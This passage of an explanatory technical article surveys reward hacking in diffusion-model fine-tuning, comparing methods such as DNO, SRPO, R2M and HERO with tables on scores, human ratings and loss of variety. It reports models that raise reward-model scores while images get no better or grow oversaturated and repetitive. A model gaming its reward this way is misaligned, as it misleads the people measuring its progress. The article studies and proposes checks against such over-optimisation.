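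The average score rises almost a hundredfold, but no picture gets better. A test on held-out images from the original model would hardly reveal the problem, because only one in a hundred of those images shows it.

The penalty slows this process but also slows real improvement. *Explicit Critic Guidance for Aligning Diffusion Models* (2026) confirms that the penalty slows the growth of the reward. *GARDO* (2025) describes a method that periodically replaces the reference model with a newer one, so that the penalty doesn't tie the generator to a poor starting point. In the example, replacing the reference model would not be enough by itself, because two rounds with $\lambda = 1$ and a reset in between give the same 36% as one round with $\lambda = 0.5$. GARDO also accounts for the reward model's uncertainty. According to the survey *Advances in GRPO for Generation Models* (2026), it does so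 because reward hacking often occurs on images for which the reward model is very uncertain.

### Higher scores, worse pictures

In *MIRA*, Zhai, Singh and colleagues (2025) studied direct noise optimisation (DNO), which leaves Stable Diffusion v1.5 unchanged and adjusts the noise behind each image over 50 steps to raise a reward. They also tested their own method, MIRA, which adds a penalty when the adjusted noise leads to images unlike those the model would normally produce. The table shows results for 45 animal prompts, with the Aesthetic Score, an automatic rating of beauty, as the reward. CLIPScore measures how well the image matches the prompt, and GPT-4o judged the comparisons.

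| Method | Aesthetic Score | CLIPScore | Wins against original model |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original model | 5.37 | not reported | |
| DDPO | 5.62 | 24.9 | 51% |
| DNO | 9.04 | 23.0 | 42% |
| MIRA | 5.65 | 26.0 | 60% |

DNO raised the score by 68%, but GPT-4o preferred its images to the original model's on only 19 of the 45 prompts. That is about one standard error below half, so the result shows neither a detectable improvement nor clear harm. GPT-4o was also instructed to avoid oversaturated images, and oversaturation is a typical fault of DNO.

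People's judgements support the same conclusion. In a study with 100 volunteers, MIRA won 80.3% of comparisons with DNO, although its Aesthetic Score was far lower. On the larger model SDXL, with a different reward, it won only 55.75%. The clearest failures came from deliberately crude rewards. When Zhai and colleagues rewarded darkness, DNO produced almost black pictures and left out the white cat specified in the prompt.

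Shen, Li and colleagues (2025), in *Directly Aligning the Full Diffusion Trajectory with Fine-Grained Human Preference*, found a similar pattern after fine-tuning the image generator FLUX.1-dev with the reward model HPSv2.1. Two of the methods they compared, ReFL and DRaFT, pass the reward's gradient back through the last denoising steps, while DanceGRPO uses a policy gradient. Annotators then rated images generated from 500 prompts, with five people assigned to each prompt.

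| Method | HPSv2.1 score | Rated "excellent" for realism | Rated "excellent" overall |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original FLUX | 0.289 | 8.2% | 5.3% |
| ReFL | 0.298 | 5.5% | 3.1% |
| DRaFT | 0.296 | 8.3% | 4.7% |
| DanceGRPO | 0.297 | 5.3% | 3.7% |
| SRPO | 0.289 | 38.9% | 29.4% |

The first three methods raised the reward, but none raised the overall rating. DanceGRPO's realism rating fell by 2.9 points, which is between 1.8 and about four standard errors. The lower figure assumes that the five ratings for each prompt always agree, and the higher figure assumes that all 2,500 ratings are independent.

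SRPO, the method that Shen and colleagues propose, scores each image against two versions of the prompt, one with a wanted description such as "realistic" and one with an unwanted description. With $f(x)$ for the image's embedding and $C_1$ and $C_2$ for the embeddings of the two texts, the reward is

$$r(x) = f(x) \cdot (C_1 - C_2).$$

Any bias that raises both scores equally cancels out. This resembles subtracting the bad centroid from the good one, except that the anchors come from words and the embedding is fixed. However, SRPO's large gain in realism isn't due only to avoiding over-optimisation, because SRPO was the only method whose reward explicitly targeted realism.

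The faults differ from one reward model to another. Shen and colleagues report that HPSv2 favours reddish tones, PickScore purple images and ImageReward overexposed ones. *Understanding Reward Hacking in Text-to-Image Reinforcement Learning* (2026) found that every type of reward it examined gave high scores to images with unrealistic artefacts. Its remedy is a second reward that penalises artefacts.

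Over-optimisation can also make images more alike. *Explicit Critic Guidance for Aligning Diffusion Models* describes generators that converge on the same few styles and colours. *Taming Preference Mode Collapse via Directional Decoupling Alignment in Diffusion Reinforcement Learning* (2025) calls this preference mode collapse and introduces the DivGenBench benchmark to measure it.

### Updating the reward model during training

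If the trouble is that the generator changes and the reward model does not, an obvious remedy is to keep training the reward model. Huang, Xia and colleagues (2026), in *Real-Time Aligned Reward Model beyond Semantics*, did this for language models. Their method, R2M, repeats the following steps:

1. The language model writes several answers to each question. The program keeps its hidden states, the internal numbers it computes while processing an answer.
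2. The reward model combines these hidden states with its own reading of the answer and gives a score.
3. The scores train the language model.
4. The program pairs the highest- and lowest-scoring answers to each question. It then updates a small part of the reward model with the Bradley-Terry loss and a second loss that spreads the scores apart.

The table compares three reward models used with the same reinforcement learning algorithm. The figures are win rates, adjusted for length in the dialogue test.

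| Reward model | Dialogue (Llama 3 8B) | Summaries (Pythia 2.8B) |
|---|---|---|
| Frozen | 28.4% | 75.3% |
| Only the scoring head updated | 31.0% | 66.9% |
| R2M | 34.5% | 81.6% |

R2M did best on both tasks. In the dialogue test, its answers were shorter than those from the language model trained with the frozen reward model, so its better result wasn't due to longer answers. The reward model's accuracy on a fixed test set rose from 72.3% to 77.4% in one run and 78.6% in another. This shows that the reward model improved, but it doesn't directly measure accuracy on the language model's latest answers.

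Huang and colleagues write that updating only the scoring head beats ordinary training, but the middle row shows that it lowered the win rate on summaries by 8.4 points. Both kinds of update use labels that the reward model produced itself. If it gives a flawed answer the top score, the next update trains it to rank that answer best. SAIL had a related problem in work by He and colleagues, where it became overconfident without human-labelled pairs.

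Real images or videos can supply information that the reward model's own scores lack. *CoRe* (2026) describes training a reward model alongside a video generator, with five to ten reward-model updates for each generator update. The gap between the scores of generated and real videos kept growing with a fixed reward but stayed near zero with CoRe. The paper notes that a video can match a good video's score without matching its quality, so a closed gap is only partial evidence of success.

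*The Image as Its Own Reward* (2025) applies a similar idea to images. When both used PickScore, its method won 70% of image-quality comparisons against an otherwise similar method. The paper still found that optimising PickScore tends to reduce image quality.

### Relabelling every batch

HERO's human evaluator supplies new judgements in every round. If garish pictures became common, she could mark them bad in the next batch, and the embedding would train on those labels before it scored anything. A mistaken preference for bad images should therefore not last long.

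This protection covers only the faults she notices and cares about. Hiranaka and colleagues gave their evaluators success conditions, such as one blue rose in a vase, and did not ask them to consider beauty. Image quality could therefore have declined as the success rate rose, but three automatic measures suggest that it didn't. During training, ImageReward stayed roughly level and two measures of how well images match the prompt improved. These results are useful evidence because HERO trained on none of the three measures, but they cover only about eight batches.

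HERO applies the reward only to the last few denoising steps, which might cause problems in longer runs. Shen and colleagues used PickScore to train separate models on early, late and all steps. Annotators found signs of reward hacking most often in the model trained only on late steps, which Shen and colleagues attribute to PickScore's bias toward smooth images. HERO has no such built-in bias, but the late steps control texture, which an evaluator who looks at an image for half a second may overlook.

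Relabelling also can't prevent repetition, because each label applies to a single image. A model that generates the same good image 64 times gets 64 good labels. With binary rewards, the updates then stop because every image has the same reward. Similarity scores keep moving the model towards the favourite as long as some good images resemble it more than others do.

This is a form of over-optimisation that human labels don't correct. On the mountain prompt, for example, 99.5% of HERO's final images were successful, so a binary reward would have provided almost no further training signal, but the similarity reward could still have made the images less varied.

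### How much variety HERO loses

Hiranaka and colleagues measured variety by comparing every pair of images in a batch:

$$D = 1 - \frac{2}{N(N-1)} \sum_{i<j} \cos(u_i, u_j),$$

where $u_i$ is the CLIP embedding of image $i$ and $N$ is the number of images. $D$ is 0 if all the embeddings point in the same direction and rises as the images become less alike.

The HERO paper reports that HERO's images were slightly less varied than those from the original Stable Diffusion. They were generally more varied than DreamBooth's, except on the black cat and mountain tasks, and about as varied as images generated from prompts rewritten by GPT-4. The paper adds that variety may fall as training progresses.

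A slight fall in $D$ can hide a larger change. Suppose two pictures of green mountains have a similarity of 0.9, as do two of snowy mountains, but a green and a snowy picture have a similarity of 0.7. In a large batch, the measure gives the following results.

| Green | Snowy | $D$ |
|---|---|---|
| 50% | 50% | 0.20 |
| 90% | 10% | 0.14 |
| 95% | 5% | 0.12 |
| 100% | 0% | 0.10 |

If the model starts with 5% snowy pictures and stops drawing them, $D$ falls by only 0.02. But some loss of variety is desirable. Pictures can fail in many ways, such as having no vase, two roses or the wrong colour, so removing the failures can make the batch more uniform. Measuring $D$ among only the good images, at the start and at the end, would separate this effect from a loss of variety among the good images.

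### The effect of reusing noise

HERO's reuse of starting noise can also narrow the results. With the usual settings, most images come to share an ancestor over several batches.

If each batch has 20 good images and success doesn't depend on ancestry, we can calculate how closely the starting noises in the eighth batch are related.

| Share drawn from the favourite's noise | Pairs with a common ancestor | Average cosine similarity of the noises |
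|---|---|---|
| 0 | 30% | 0.23 |
| 0.5 | 91% | 0.76 |
| 1 | 100% | 0.94 |

Fresh noise would have an average similarity near 0. The images vary more than would be expected from these figures, because the sampler adds new randomness at every step. Zhai and colleagues also show that very similar starting noises can produce markedly different images. This may explain why HERO's measured loss of variety was small.

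Hiranaka and colleagues warn that a larger share may reduce variety, but when they tested the three shares on the black cat prompt, they reported only success rates, which differed little. A share of 0 might be better for someone who wants varied pictures, since it keeps many more ancestors and lowers the success rate little, if at all.

The same test included fresh random noise in every batch, which apparently made success grow more slowly or hardly at all. The similarity reward alone therefore doesn't explain HERO's efficiency. The noise is probably part of the reason HERO needed fewer labels than D3PO on hands, though a test on cats can't show how much it contributed.

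A simple model suggests that it could be large. Let $s$ be the chance that a given starting noise leads to a good picture, with mean $\bar s$ across noises. If the program draws evenly from the noises behind good pictures, and each new noise keeps its parent's chance of success, the average in the next batch is

$$\frac{\mathbb{E}[s^2]}{\mathbb{E}[s]} = \bar s + \frac{\mathrm{Var}(s)}{\bar s}.$$

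The original model succeeded on 42% of cat pictures. If $s$ has a standard deviation of 0.25, one round of selection raises the success rate to 57% without any training. If $s$ also follows a beta distribution, seven rounds raise it to 83%, which is more than the 75% that HERO achieved. If the standard deviation is only 0.10, seven rounds raise it to 55%.

Nobody has reported this standard deviation for HERO's prompts. To measure it, the original model could draw four more pictures from each of the roughly 27 noises that gave good cats in the first batch, and the evaluator could label all 108 in about a minute. If about 42% were good, the starting noise would have no effect on success. A much higher share would mean that selection alone explains part of HERO's gain.

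### Transfer to new prompts

HERO trains on one prompt, but Hiranaka and colleagues found that some of what it learns carries over to others. In one test, they trained the model on the prompt "sexy" to avoid nudity. They then generated images from 14 other suggestive prompts from D3PO's tests, such as "provocative art" and "artistic body". The share of safe images rose from 57.5% to 87.0%.

One of the new prompts, "sexy pose", was not very different from the old one. Hiranaka and colleagues also give no score for how well the images match the new prompts, and a model that ignored the prompt and drew a landscape would count as safe.

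In a second test, they used the models of two evaluators, one who had preferred green mountains and one who had preferred snowy ones. Given the prompt "hiker watching beautiful mountains from the top of a hill", each model still produced the scenery its evaluator preferred. This result is shown only in sample images, without a count of how often it happened.

Both tests used the saved noises as well as the trained weights. A noise that led to a clothed figure or a snowy slope for one prompt might do the same for a related prompt, even in the original model. For the safety test, the published results cover only two of the four combinations of noises and weights needed to separate their effects.

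| | Ordinary noise | Saved noise |
|---|---|---|
| Original weights | 57.5% | not reported |
| Trained weights | not reported | 87.0% |

If the trained weights reached about 87% with ordinary noise, the model would have learned something general about safe images. If the original weights reached 87% with the saved noise, the training would have added nothing on these prompts. Testing these combinations requires no further training.

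Even if the weights explain all the transfer, the evaluator would have to start labelling again to improve the results on "artistic body". A reward model could score images for all 14 prompts without new labels, although its scores may not match what one person wants, as with PickScore and the train window.

HERO shows that collecting human feedback during training is practical for one prompt. For 10,000 prompts it is impractical, as *Reward Sharpness-Aware Fine-Tuning for Diffusion Models* (2026) says, and that paper treats reward models as a scalable substitute. An engineer who trains on many prompts could still periodically ask a person to label 256 images from the current generator. This takes about two minutes and measures the share of good images to within about three percentage points. If the reward keeps rising while that share stays flat or falls, it is time to stop training or collect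 new labels for the reward model.
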